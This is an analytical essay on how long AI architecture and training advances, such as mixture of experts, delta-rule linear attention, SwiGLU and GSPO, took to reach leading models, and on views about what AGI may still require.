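The seven years from January 2017 to Google's announcement in 2024 split into four years of waiting and three of work, but both numbers are uncertain. The GShard compiler made the technique much easier to use but wasn't strictly necessary, since the 2017 team had managed without it. Other obstacles remained after 2021. The largest Switch model did poorly on reasoning tasks after further training, and in 2022 new software made mixture-of-experts models about ten times more efficient to run. If that software was the last missing input, the split is five years of waiting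 and two of work.

A 2022 analysis described by Fedus, Dean and Zoph may also have given developers misleading evidence. It implied that sparse models would lose their advantage at around 900 billion parameters, but all the models it used were trained on 130 billion tokens, far fewer than Chinchilla was trained on.

The adoption date is also debatable. In 2021 Google researchers trained GLaM, a mixture of experts that outperformed GPT-3 when given no examples of a task or only one. If GLaM counts as a leading model, the lag was about five years, and nearly all of it was waiting. Mixtures of experts are now nearly universal among leading open-weight models. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 such models from September 2026, and ten of them activate only part of their parameters for each token.

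### Linear attention with the delta rule

Standard attention compares each token with all the earlier ones. Its cost therefore grows with the square of the text's length, and when it writes, the model has to keep data on every earlier token. Linear attention, which Tan and colleagues date to 2020, replaces this growing store with a table of fixed size, the matrix *S*. Each token supplies a key *k*, which works like an address, and a value *v* to store there. The simplest version adds each new entry to what the table already holds:

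*S*<sub>t</sub> = *S*<sub>t−1</sub> + *v*<sub>t</sub>*k*<sub>t</sub><sup>T</sup>.

In a long text, the keys start to overlap and the stored values blur together. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, therefore let the model correct old entries with the delta rule:

*S*<sub>t</sub> = *S*<sub>t−1</sub> − *β*<sub>t</sub>(*S*<sub>t−1</sub>*k*<sub>t</sub> − *v*<sub>t</sub>)*k*<sub>t</sub><sup>T</sup>.

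The term *S*<sub>t−1</sub>*k*<sub>t</sub> is the value currently stored under the key, and *β*, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error to correct. Suppose the table holds 5 under a key of length one and the new value is 3. Addition leaves 8, while the delta rule leaves 3 if *β* is 1 and 4 if *β* is 0.5.

The components are much older than 2021. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) traces the delta rule to Widrow and Hoff in 1960, and Schlag and colleagues showed that linear attention is equivalent to a kind of network from the early 1990s. But the advance was combining them, so the lag starts in February 2021.

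It worked in small experiments, but the training method had to update the table one token at a time, which left most of a GPU idle. In June 2024 Yang and colleagues found a way to do the same calculation in parallel. They rewrote the update as

*S*<sub>t</sub> = *S*<sub>t−1</sub>(*I* − *β*<sub>t</sub>*k*<sub>t</sub>*k*<sub>t</sub><sup>T</sup>) + *β*<sub>t</sub>*v*<sub>t</sub>*k*<sub>t</sub><sup>T</sup>,

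where *I* is the identity matrix. Processing many tokens then means multiplying many matrices of the form in brackets, and numerical mathematicians already had a compact way to represent such products. The GPU can work on a chunk of tokens at once and pass the table on only between chunks. With chunks of 64, a text of 4,096 tokens takes 64 steps in sequence instead of 4,096.

Besides more speed, the 2021 design needed a different formula for normalizing the keys and queries. Yang and colleagues changed the formula, which lowered perplexity from 31.1 to 28.0 in models of 340 million parameters, compared with 28.4 for a transformer. With the old formula, even a fast version of the design would have done worse than the transformer.

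The delta rule also needed some layers of full attention. At 1.3 billion parameters, the pure delta-rule model scored 50% at extracting facts from web pages, while the transformer scored 67%. With full attention in just two layers, the delta-rule model scored 71%.

Leading developers have adopted such mixed designs. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next combined delta-rule layers with full attention in 2025. The lag to 2025 thus consists of about three years and four months of waiting, followed by roughly a year of work. By September 2026, five of the 11 models in Tan and colleagues' comparison used about three delta-rule layers for each layer of another kind of attention. All 11 kept some way to look up individual tokens. However, the Chinese company MiniMax dropped a different form of linear attention from its later models.

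### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

When STaR appeared in 2022, programs that check answers were decades old, and laboratories already had the software and algorithms for reinforcement learning on language models from RLHF. The missing input was most likely a pretrained model good enough to learn from its own attempts.

If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 16 independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>16</sup>.

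| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 16 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |

A model in the first row would fail all 16 attempts at more than 98% of such problems, so training would have no correct answers to reinforce on those problems. A model in the last row could learn from most of them. A moderate improvement in pretraining could therefore make a previously useless method work.

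The evidence that this happened is thin. Forethought mentions work in which this kind of training leveled off at much lower performance in small models than in larger ones that had trained for longer. STaR suggests that some 2022 models were already good enough for a first version of the technique. Easier problems would also have given weaker models more successes to learn from, so the threshold depends on the training problems as well as the model.

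Researchers could date this input by training open-weight models from each year since 2019 with today's method on the same problems and finding the earliest model that improves substantially. Until someone does this, nobody can say how much of the two-year gap between STaR and o1 was due to waiting for this input.

### When the missing input is itself an insight

One weakness of splitting the lag is that "missing supporting algorithm" may be just another name for the hard part of the idea. Someone who dates the mixture of experts from 1991, for example, could report a 26-year wait for a way to run only a few experts. That would count the one step that might be a conceptual insight as a missing input, and make the idea look shallow. With enough ingenuity, someone could explain away almost any slow insight this way.

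Raters can limit this problem by asking why people developed the input. If it was for other purposes, as with GPUs, the time spent waiting for it isn't evidence about the idea's depth. If it was for the technique, raters should check whether the system still computes the same thing with it. If it does, the input is engineering, and the time spent finding it still counts as waiting. If it doesn't, raters should apply the three novelty questions to the input. If any answer is yes, the input is a separate insight, and the time spent finding it doesn't count as waiting. If raters disagree, they should report the lag with and without that time.

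By this rule, the GShard compiler and the parallel algorithm for the delta rule are engineering, because the model computes the same results with or without them. The new normalization formula changes the results, but none of the three answers is yes, so it is an increment. How to classify running only a few experts is debatable, but it is part of the 2017 advance itself, so it doesn't affect the wait after 2017.

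| Advance | Start | Last missing input | Wait | Work afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | January 2017 | Simpler, stable training (January 2021) | 4 years | About 3 years |
| Linear attention with the delta rule | February 2021 | Parallel training and better normalization (June 2024) | 3 years 4 months | About 1 year |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 2022 | Capable pretrained models (date unknown) | Unknown | At most about 2 years |

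The rule treats the parallel algorithm as engineering, even though finding it took considerable skill, because the rule defines insights by what they change rather than by how clever they are. If the lag hypothesis is read as a claim about difficulty, those three years and four months are evidence for it.

Some of these waits were also within researchers' control. Noam Shazeer, the lead author of the 2017 paper, also co-wrote the GShard and Switch papers, so the people who wanted the missing inputs built them. Such a wait depends on how many people work on the idea, and a laboratory that believed in mixture of experts in 2017 could have shortened the wait by assigning more people to it.

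## Testing whether adoption speed matches the kind of advance

If the lag hypothesis is right, sorting advances by adoption lag should also roughly sort them by novelty. Twelve well-known cases are enough for an initial check.

Multi-query attention reduces the computing resources a transformer needs to generate text. SwiGLU is a formula for the feed-forward layer, the part of a transformer that processes each token on its own. Rotary position encoding lets attention account for the distance between two tokens. Muon is an optimizer that reshapes each update to a matrix of parameters so that a few directions don't dominate it. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), the Alibaba method that reached released models within days, changes one ratio in the reinforcement learning loss.

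An advance's novelty score is the number of the three novelty questions answered yes: whether, compared with leading language models of the time, it changed what the system learns, what it learns from, or the principle by which it learns. Where the third answer is debatable, the score is a range. Generality is the number of kinds of data or task (text, images, games, robots) in the work used to set the start dates. A missing input is something leading developers lacked when the idea was first stated.

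| Advance | First stated | First workable | First leading model | Lag in years from each start | Novelty | Generality | Missing input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | January 2017 | June 2020 | Gemini 1.5, February 2024 | 7.1 / 3.7 | 0–1 | 1 | Software, stable training |
| RLHF | June 2017 | September 2019 | davinci-003, November 2022 | 5.4 / 3.2 | 2 | 3 | A language model worth steering |
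| Linear attention with the delta rule | February 2021 | June 2024 | Qwen3-Next, September 2025 | 4.6 / 1.3 | 0–1 | 1 | Parallel training method |
| Verifiable-reward training | March 2022 | March 2022 | o1, September 2024 | 2.5 / 2.5 | 2 | 1 | Capable pretrained models (inferred) |
| Multi-query attention | November 2019 | November 2019 | PaLM, April 2022 | 2.4 / 2.4 | 0 | 1 | None known |
| SwiGLU | February 2020 | February 2020 | PaLM, April 2022 | 2.2 / 2.2 | 0 | 1 | None known |
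| Rotary position encoding | Early 2021 | April 2021 | PaLM, April 2022 | 1.2 / 1.0 | 0 | 1 | None known |
| Transformer | June 2017 | June 2017 | GPT, June 2018 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0–1 | 1 | None known |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | May 2023 | May 2023 | Llama 3, April 2024 | At most 0.9 | 0–1 | 1 | None known |
| Muon | Late 2024 | Late 2024 | Kimi K2, July 2025 | About 0.7 | 0 | 2 | None known |
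| Chinchilla scaling | March 2022 | March 2022 | Chinchilla, March 2022 | 0 | 0 | 1 | None known |
| GSPO | July 2025 | July 2025 | Qwen3 update, July 2025 | 0 | 0 | 1 | None known |

Some of the dates are judgement calls. The mixture of experts gets June 2020 as its workable date because leading models use it inside transformers, and GShard was the first large system to do so. Rotary encoding could be dated from early 2021, when Jianlin Su described it in blog posts, according to EleutherAI's *rotary embeddings*, or from 20 April, when Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) submitted *RoFormer*. DPO's adoption date is an upper bound, since another leading model may have used it before Llama 3.

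Only RLHF and Muon score above 1 for generality, so generality can't explain the lags in this sample. The transformer scores 1 because its inventors tested it on language. The score excludes its later spread to avoid hindsight bias.

### Lags by class

Six advances have a novelty score of zero and count as engineering increments. RLHF and verifiable-reward training are conceptual insights. The classification of the other four depends on the third question. The transformer, the mixture of experts and linear attention all change how a network processes its input but not its training goal, while DPO has the same goal as RLHF but doesn't use reinforcement learning.

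| Start date | Debatable cases count as | Median lag, insights | Median lag, increments |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stated | Insights | 3.6 years | 1.0 year |
| First workable | Insights | 1.9 years | 0.9 years |
| First stated | Increments | 4.0 years | 1.1 years |
| First workable | Increments | 2.9 years | 1.0 year |

Insights took longer to be adopted than increments in every row of the table, as the lag hypothesis predicts. With the debatable cases counted as insights, the gap is 2.6 years, but it shrinks to one year when measured from the first workable form of each idea. More than half of the gap was time researchers spent getting the ideas to work.

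Comparing each of the six possible insights with each of the six increments gives 36 pairs. Counting from the first statement, the insight was adopted more slowly in 30 of them. Randomly shuffling the class labels would produce at least 30 such pairs about 3% of the time.

That would be respectable evidence if these twelve advances were a random sample, but they are famous successes, and anyone who scores them for novelty already knows roughly how long each took to be adopted. They are also not independent. Noam Shazeer wrote or co-wrote the papers behind four of them (the transformer, the mixture of experts, multi-query attention and SwiGLU). Three of the adoption dates come from PaLM, a Google model that combined multi-query attention, SwiGLU and rotary encoding, according to the catalogue *Transformer models* (2023). If Google had trained PaLM a year earlier, two of the lags would have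 been more than a year and the third close to zero, with no change in the ideas.

Another problem with the two lags of zero is that they reflect when the companies chose to publish rather than how long they took to adopt the ideas internally. DeepMind presented the scaling rule in the same paper as Chinchilla, the model it trained to demonstrate the rule, and Alibaba published GSPO when its own models were already using it.

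Other ways of dividing the twelve advances separate slow from fast adoption about as well as class does, or better. The seven advances from 2017 to 2021 have a median lag of 2.4 years, and the five from 2022 onwards have a median of 0.7. The earlier advance was adopted more slowly in 31 of the 35 pairs that compare the two periods. Part of that difference is an artefact, because an idea from 2025 that will take five years to be adopted can't be on the list yet. But the difference between classes doesn't come only from the period, since the possible insight was still slower in 15 of 18 pairs from the same period.

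Missing inputs separate slow from fast adoption better than any other factor considered here. The four advances that lacked an input took at least 2.5 years from first statement to adoption, and the eight that lacked nothing took at most 2.4. Among those eight, the two possible insights (the transformer and DPO) were slower than an increment in six of 12 pairs, as expected by chance. So in this small sample, depth explains none of the remaining difference in speed once missing inputs are accounted for. If verifiable-reward training had what it needed in 2022, the figure becomes 12 of 18, and depth may explain a little.

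This result needs the same scepticism as the first, because hindsight may have biased the judgement of which advances lacked an input in favour of the result. No increment in the sample lacked an input, so the two explanations can't be fully separated.

Twelve hand-picked cases can refute a universal rule and show how much an answer depends on the dates, but they can't give the average delay for insights in general because they leave out the failures.

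### The transformer

The transformer is the best-known counterexample to the lag hypothesis. It replaced the central mechanism of language networks, and OpenAI built its first GPT on it within a year.

A developer in 2017 could try the transformer with existing translation data, benchmarks and chips, and the chips suited it better than they suited the LSTM. A single transformer matched the strongest earlier translation system with about a twenty-third of the training computation, so anyone who trained such systems could recover the cost of the test from the first successful run. The gain grew with scale, but it was already large at the scale people were using.

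One way to rescue the hypothesis is to change the end date. If adoption is measured to the release of ChatGPT, as Scott Alexander does, the transformer becomes one of the slowest cases, and the count rises from 30 of 36 pairs to 33. But developers were using transformers long before ChatGPT, so this end date measures the wait for a product that also needed RLHF and far larger training runs.

The other option is to deny that the transformer was a conceptual insight. Because it left the training task unchanged, a strict rater would answer no to all three novelty questions. If it counts as an increment, it is no longer an exception, and the remaining insights were adopted more slowly in 31 of 35 pairs. But this definition of insight excludes the most influential architecture of the period. Someone who worries that AGI needs "another transformer" would then be worrying about an engineering increment,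 and this sample suggests that developers adopt those quickly.

### Multi-query attention and SwiGLU

Multi-query attention is the opposite case, a small local change that took more than two years to be adopted. A transformer's attention layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. In the standard design, each head makes its own keys and values for every token. To write the next token, the model has to fetch the keys and values of all the earlier ones from memory, and chips fetch numbers much more slowly than they multiply them.

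Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, proposed that all the heads share one set of keys and values. For a text of *n* tokens, a model of width *d* with *h* heads, and a batch of *b* texts, memory accesses per arithmetic operation are roughly proportional to

*n*/*d* + 1/*b* in the standard design, and *n*/(*dh*) + 1/*b* with shared keys and values.

With *n*, *d* and *b* all at 1,024 and eight heads, the figure drops from about 1.0 to 0.13. In Shazeer's translation tests, the part of the model that produces the output took 3.8 microseconds per token instead of 46. Quality hardly fell, and on a separate language modelling benchmark, perplexity rose from 29.9 to 30.2.

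The change was very local, removing one letter from a few equations in the code. Testing it took little compute, since each test model trained in two to three hours on a 32-core cluster of Google's AI chips. Google also had someone who understood the idea, because Shazeer worked there and later co-authored the PaLM paper.

The most likely reason for the delay is that few developers yet had the problem that multi-query attention solves. Sharing keys and values barely changes training time and doesn't improve benchmark scores, but it helps when a model generates a lot of text. DeepMind's AlphaCode, which generated huge numbers of candidate programs for each contest problem and kept a few, was an early large system with that need. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) gives the resources needed for sampling as the reason for using multi-query attention, although the largest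 version shared keys and values only partially, with 16 sets for 48 query heads. For PaLM, *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) reports that an optimized form of the method allowed texts up to 32 times longer on the same 64 chips.

The table does not count the need for a method as an input. Counting it would strengthen the missing-input explanation, because multi-query attention would also have lacked an input. But "input" would then cover any reason a developer might have for not adopting a method, which would make the explanation nearly impossible to refute.

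The low-compute trial also failed to reveal a serious drawback. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) reports training several larger models from scratch with multi-query attention. The loss spiked repeatedly during pretraining, and the models broke down as soon as they were fine-tuned on long inputs. In May 2023, more than three years after Shazeer's paper, some well-known models, such as LLaMA, still did not use multi-query attention.

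Their remedy was grouped-query attention, in which each group of heads shares one set of keys and values. They converted an existing model by averaging its keys and values within each group, then training it for 5% as many steps as its original pretraining.

| Version of the same model | Time per sample | Average score on seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 1.51 seconds | 47.2 |
| Multi-query | 0.24 seconds | 46.6 |
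| Grouped-query, eight groups | 0.28 seconds | 47.1 |

Meta used grouped-query attention in Llama 2 two months later, and Tan and colleagues find that it is still widely used in recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. By 2023 many more developers were serving large models to the public, so demand may explain the short lag as much as the better design does.

SwiGLU took almost as long as multi-query attention, and lack of demand is a poor excuse in its case because it improves the model itself. A standard feed-forward layer multiplies its input *x* by a matrix, applies a simple formula to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix. SwiGLU adds a third matrix and uses one product to scale the other:

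output = (Swish(*xW*) ⊗ *xV*)*W*<sub>2</sub>,

where ⊗ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and Swish(*z*) is *z* times a number between 0 and 1 that grows with *z*. To keep the comparison fair, Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, shrank the layers by a third so that the parameters and computation stayed the same. The loss fell from 1.677 to 1.636. At the reported speed of 0.15 seconds per step, each full pretraining run took about 22 hours.

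Shazeer had no theory of why SwiGLU worked and credited "divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the reasons as poorly understood, and lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it. Developers evidently don't need to understand a component before they adopt it. This weakens one version of the lag hypothesis, in which deep ideas are adopted late because people are slow to understand them.

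SwiGLU's lag also depends on how narrowly one defines the advance. GEGLU, introduced in the same paper, differs only in its activation function and performed equally well. Google put GEGLU into an updated version of its T5 model in 2020. If the advance is "gated feed-forward layers in transformers", the lag falls from 2.2 years to less than one year.

### GSPO and seven training frameworks

GSPO is among the advances in the table that were adopted fastest. In the training it modifies, a model learns from answers generated by a slightly older version of itself. To correct for the mismatch, earlier methods weighted each token by its probability under the new version divided by its probability under the old one. GSPO uses a single ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of the token ratios. For a two-token answer with ratios of 4 and 0.25, the earlier methods use those two extreme weights,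 while GSPO uses a weight of 1. This makes training steadier, especially for mixture-of-experts models.

Most developers outside the largest laboratories train models with open-source frameworks, which offer methods as ready-made options. Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, traced how methods from papers reached seven such frameworks for reinforcement learning on language models. The first framework added GSPO three days after the GSPO paper appeared, four more added it within a week of the paper, and all seven now offer it. One framework, however, removed GSPO a day after adding it and restored it four days later with repaired tests.

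Including a method in a framework doesn't show that leading models use it. Of the 13 technical reports on large open-weight models that Pan read, only one, a January 2026 report from the Chinese company Meituan, names GSPO. GSPO therefore took days to reach the frameworks and about six months to reach a documented large model from another company.

GSPO was also very unusual in being adopted at all. In the month it appeared, 43 other papers proposed general reinforcement learning methods for language models, and two of those methods were added to any of the frameworks. Pan counted 1,598 such methods from January 2025 to June 2026, of which 37 (2.3%) were added. Of the 1,561 left out, 1,500 were not cited in any discussion thread, and maintainers publicly declined or redirected proposals for only 12.

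Frameworks that included new methods did so quickly. For the 49 methods in Pan's catalogue from 2025 or later with an exact date of first inclusion, the median time from paper to framework was 30 days. This median leaves out methods that were not included, so it doesn't estimate how long a new method should expect to wait. It also doesn't show that inclusion became less likely. Pan followed papers from five successive quarters for 180 days each. The number included stayed between five and seven per quarter while the number of papers rose from 72 to 386, so the share included fell from 6.9% to 1.3%.

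Pan compared 31 methods from 2025 that frameworks had included with a random sample of 150 that no framework had included, to see which methods frameworks adopt. The percentages exclude papers that did not report the relevant feature.

| Feature of the paper | Included | Not included |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a coefficient, clip, mask or weight in the existing loss | 29% | 9% |
| Adds a training stage or a model | 26% | 53% |
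| Trained a model of at least 30 billion parameters | 41% | 10% |
| Released its training code | 44% | 44% |

Scaling the sample up to all 769 general methods from 2025 gives rough estimates that about 12% of the methods that adjusted an existing loss reached a framework, compared with about 2% of those that added a stage or a model.

Pan compares which methods get in but not how long the different kinds of change wait, so the result can't confirm the lag hypothesis, though it seems to support it. A lower rate of inclusion could mean that new training stages wait longer, or that more of them never get in because they don't work. The categories also describe a change's form rather than its depth, so a new training stage may be a shallow idea that is awkward to install. At best, the study shows an advantage for local changes.

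Local changes need less code, but that explains only a small part of that advantage. Pan tested this explanation and found only a weak relationship. The median contribution changed 88 lines for an adjustment to an existing loss, 80 for a new term and 141 for a new stage or model, and an engineer can write any of these in days.

The evidence from large models is easier to interpret, but it is confounded by the fact that teams able to train models with 30 billion parameters tend to be well funded and well known. Of the included papers, 90% had an author from industry, compared with 64% of the rest. The gap in model size remains when Pan removes every paper from the companies that maintain the frameworks, at 6 of 19 against 9 of 119. Large experiments may attract attention, or they may convince cautious maintainers that the method works.

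### The cost of a trial

The sociologist Everett Rogers, who studied how innovations spread, used the word "trialability" for how easily people can try something on a limited scale, as when a farmer sows one field with a new seed. He divided adoption into five steps, which *Innovation adoption* (Zhai, Ding and Zhang, 2021) lists as knowledge, persuasion, decision, implementation and confirmation. When an idea is easy to try, people move from hearing of it to deciding on it more quickly.

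In AI, this gives a third explanation of the lags, which is that developers adopt an advance quickly when it is cheap to test, whether or not it is deep. Suppose a change would save 10% of a training run that costs $50 million, and engineers give it a one-in-five chance of working. The expected saving is $1 million, so a trial is worth running at $100,000 but not at $3 million. If cheaper chips later cut the cost of the $3 million trial to $500,000, it becomes worth running without any new insight into the idea.

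Depth affects adoption speed only indirectly, through the work needed to try an idea. A conceptual insight tends to force engineers to rebuild other parts of the system before they can test it. Deep ideas would then be adopted slowly on average, as the lag hypothesis holds, but a deep idea that is easy to test, such as the transformer, would be adopted quickly.

Rotary encoding fits too. It rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. At 10 degrees per position, the tokens at positions 3 and 5 turn by 30 and 50 degrees, and those at 103 and 105 turn by 1,030 and 1,050. The difference is 20 degrees both times, so the match between two tokens depends on the distance between them, not on where they are in the text. Li (2026) points out in *Position Encoding in Transformers* that this leaves the standard attention product in place, whereas earlier distance-based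 methods had to add information for every pair of tokens. Engineers could try it by changing a few lines of code.

EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, published its own write-up of rotary encoding on the day Su and colleagues submitted their paper. In tests across many setups, rotary encoding had matched or beaten the alternatives. The group used it later that year in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) said they kept it in the next model, *GPT-NeoX-20B*, because training with it had gone well.

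The same paper shows how little a team can test at full size. Black and colleagues could not feasibly search for good training settings at 20 billion parameters, so they estimated a learning rate from the ones OpenAI had published for GPT-3. They also found a mistake in their normalization code when it was too late to restart. A team in that position will prefer changes that have already worked in a similar model and avoid any it would have to try for the first time in the full-size run.

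Developers can rely on someone else's success with a method instead of testing it themselves. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method that GSPO modified, compares several answers to the same problem, so it does not need the extra network that earlier methods used to estimate how well the model was doing. The GRPO paper appeared on 5 February 2024, and the algorithm was easy to implement. According to Pan's catalogue, the first of the seven frameworks added it 350 days later, on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO. Other developers could then see it work in a model of 671 billion parameters, which reduced their need to test it themselves. They also suddenly wanted to train reasoning models, and that demand explains the timing equally well.

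Multi-query attention and SwiGLU don't fit this explanation well. Trials of each took a day or less, but adoption took more than two years. One reply is that these short trials were not informative. One modification that Tencent tested helped a small model but failed in a larger one, and Ainslie and colleagues discovered multi-query attention's instability only by training larger models. On this view, only a flagship run is an informative trial, and a developer starts one perhaps once a year.

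This reply is reasonable, but it could explain any delay, because one can always claim that a slowly adopted technique needed a larger trial to convince developers. Researchers should therefore decide how large a convincing trial must be before they look at the lag, for instance by using the largest experiment that developers ran before adopting comparable changes.

An easy trial can also delay a good idea if the result is misleading. In June 2025 a developer of one of the frameworks implemented a correction to a penalty term, saw no gain in experiments, and withdrew it. A year later, a bug fix made the corrected version the framework's default.

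### Observations that would separate the explanations

Depth, trial cost and missing inputs often occur together, so most cases fit all three. They come apart when only one of them changes.

| Observation | If depth causes the lag | If trial cost does | If missing inputs do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ideas lack no input and cost the same to test | The deeper one is slower | Similar lags | Similar lags |
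| One developer publishes a success at large scale | Others still need time to rethink their systems | Others follow soon | Others follow only if they have the input |
| A needed chip, dataset or program becomes available | Little change | Change only if trials get cheaper | Several developers adopt soon afterwards |
| Rich and poor developers know of the same idea | Similar lags | Rich developers adopt first | Similar lags, if both can get the input |

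Testing the first row requires pairs of ideas that took similar amounts of computation to try. The sample has one rough pair, the transformer and multi-query attention. Both had every known input available and could be tried with modest computation. The transformer, the deeper idea, was adopted faster. One pair proves very little, particularly since few people had the problem that multi-query attention solved. Researchers could assemble dozens of pairs by recording the computation used for the main experiment in each paper.

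Repeating old experiments with and without a later input would help separate all three explanations. If a 2017 method starts working once a 2021 optimizer is added, the missing optimizer was the obstacle. If it would have worked with 2017 components and ten times the budget, the obstacle was money. If it worked at the time on a budget several laboratories had, the remaining explanations are the idea's depth or plain neglect.

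When a framework includes a method, its users can test it by changing a setting, so the method becomes easier to try while the depth of the idea stays the same. If ease of trial affects adoption, published use of the method should rise after inclusion, relative to similar methods that were left out. Pan's data aren't enough to test this, because maintainers may choose methods that laboratories already use. Of the 13 methods from 2025 or later that three or more frameworks include, eight appear in reports on large models, but nobody knows whether inclusion or published use came first.

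Adding methods in random order would solve that problem. Pan found 17 proposed implementations of other methods still open after a median of 196 days, most without any reply from a maintainer. If maintainers drew lots to order a batch of proposals that met their standards, comparing later use of the methods added first with use of those still waiting would show how much of that use was due to the methods being easier to try.

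## Which ideas AGI may still need, and what kind they would be

Each of the twelve advances in the sample was published in a form that developers could try. People who think AGI needs further insights often mean ideas that may not yet exist in such a form. Whether the long lags of the past matter for AGI depends on which ideas, if any, are missing and whether they are increments or insights.

### Who thinks something is missing

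The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI say their models will soon rival human intelligence, which implies that current methods need only more scale and engineering. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei said at Davos in January 2026 that models would reach "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years. He describes the goal as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

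Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has spoken of one or two more breakthroughs. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), and sees hard problems ahead but no insurmountable ones. In April 2026 he named computing power as the biggest bottleneck, which is an input rather than an idea. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and now head of Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the field had returned to an "age of research" and that models generalize far worse than people. He wants to build a system that can learn any job, rather than one that already knows them all.

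Others want a different paradigm. Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for work on neural networks, said in May 2025 that scaling up language models would not produce human-level AI (Language Log, *AMI not AGI?*). He has since left Meta to found AMI Labs, which builds models of the physical world. LeCun also rejects the term AGI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which he wrote with Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), argues that human intelligence is itself specialized and proposes aiming for systems that can learn to exceed people at anything important.

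The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else, according to Astral Codex Ten. He co-signed a 2025 definition of AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Byrnes doesn't expect language models to scale to superintelligence. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (Byrnes, 2026), he imagines sealing a datacenter of real geniuses for the equivalent of 100 years, then opening it to find entirely new sciences. He doubts that a group of today's language models could produce them.

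Which ideas are still missing depends on which of these definitions is used. A system that learned every existing job during training could meet OpenAI's definition without learning anything afterwards, but it would fail the tests of Sutskever, LeCun and Byrnes, which all require a system to keep learning.

### A gap that closed in months

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. The ARC-AGI-3 test puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. People can solve all of the games.

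*Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led with 30.2% in the summer of 2026, while the next-best model scored 7.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then raised the record to 62.7% in the standard setup, where a model carries forward only the notes it selects. A second setup uses OpenAI's context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

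| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the second setup, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient in this way.

The general claim that language models can't learn unfamiliar rules from a little experience is therefore out of date. ARC Prize does not consider Astra to be AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

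### Learning from far less data

The narrower claim that models need far more data than people to become competent in the first place still holds. One commenter on Byrnes's post estimates that a talkative person, such as a teacher, speaks about 10 million tokens a year. At that rate, speaking Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens would take 140,000 years.

The comparison changes if it includes what people see. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), LeCun argues that a four-year-old has taken in more of the world by watching it than the largest chatbot has from text. If he is right, the data people learn from may differ from a chatbot's more in kind than in amount.

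LeCun's other favourite example has a similar difficulty. He points out that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, while no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. But the teenager learns quickly because of years spent watching objects move, just as Astra learned ARC-AGI-3's games in a few moves because of a vast amount of earlier training.

Researchers have no agreed proposal for reducing the data needed for that earlier learning. Of the four candidates considered here, this one is most likely to need a new idea rather than a test of an existing one. It is also the easiest to do without, if developers can keep finding or generating enough data.

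### Models of the physical world

A world model predicts what will happen next in an environment, including the results of a system's own actions. According to IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), LeCun told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that predicting words works well for programming and mathematics, but most information about the real world is much harder to predict.

His proposed design is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder *E* turns one part of a video, *x*, into a list of numbers, and does the same for another part, *y*. A predictor *P* is trained to make *P*(*E*(*x*)) close to *E*(*y*). Because the system predicts this summary of *y* instead of every pixel, it can leave out details such as how each leaf moves in the wind. The designer has to prevent the encoder from giving every video the same summary, since the predictions would then be perfect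 but contain no information about the video.

Meta published V-JEPA 2, a version for video, in June 2025. After training on more than a million hours of video and less than 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan simple pick-and-place movements for robot arms in laboratories it had not seen. In October 2026 LeCun and Randall Balestriero reported that a small model with suitable data formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger, according to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM ne*. The result supports the design, but it does not yet show better performance across the range of work that AGI would have to do.

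Hassabis agrees that text and code alone won't lead to AGI, but AI科技大本营's *现代AI九成突破都来自我们！”面对核心团队被挖，谷歌DeepMind掌门人的回应挺硬* (2026) reports that he sees DeepMind's video models as part of the answer. The missing understanding might therefore come from extending existing systems to more kinds of data. Astra also wrote down the rules of each game in a compact notation of its own and used them to plan, which weakens the claim that language models cannot form world models at all. But those worlds were simple and abstract, and the notes provide little evidence about whether Astra could control a robot in a cluttered kitchen.

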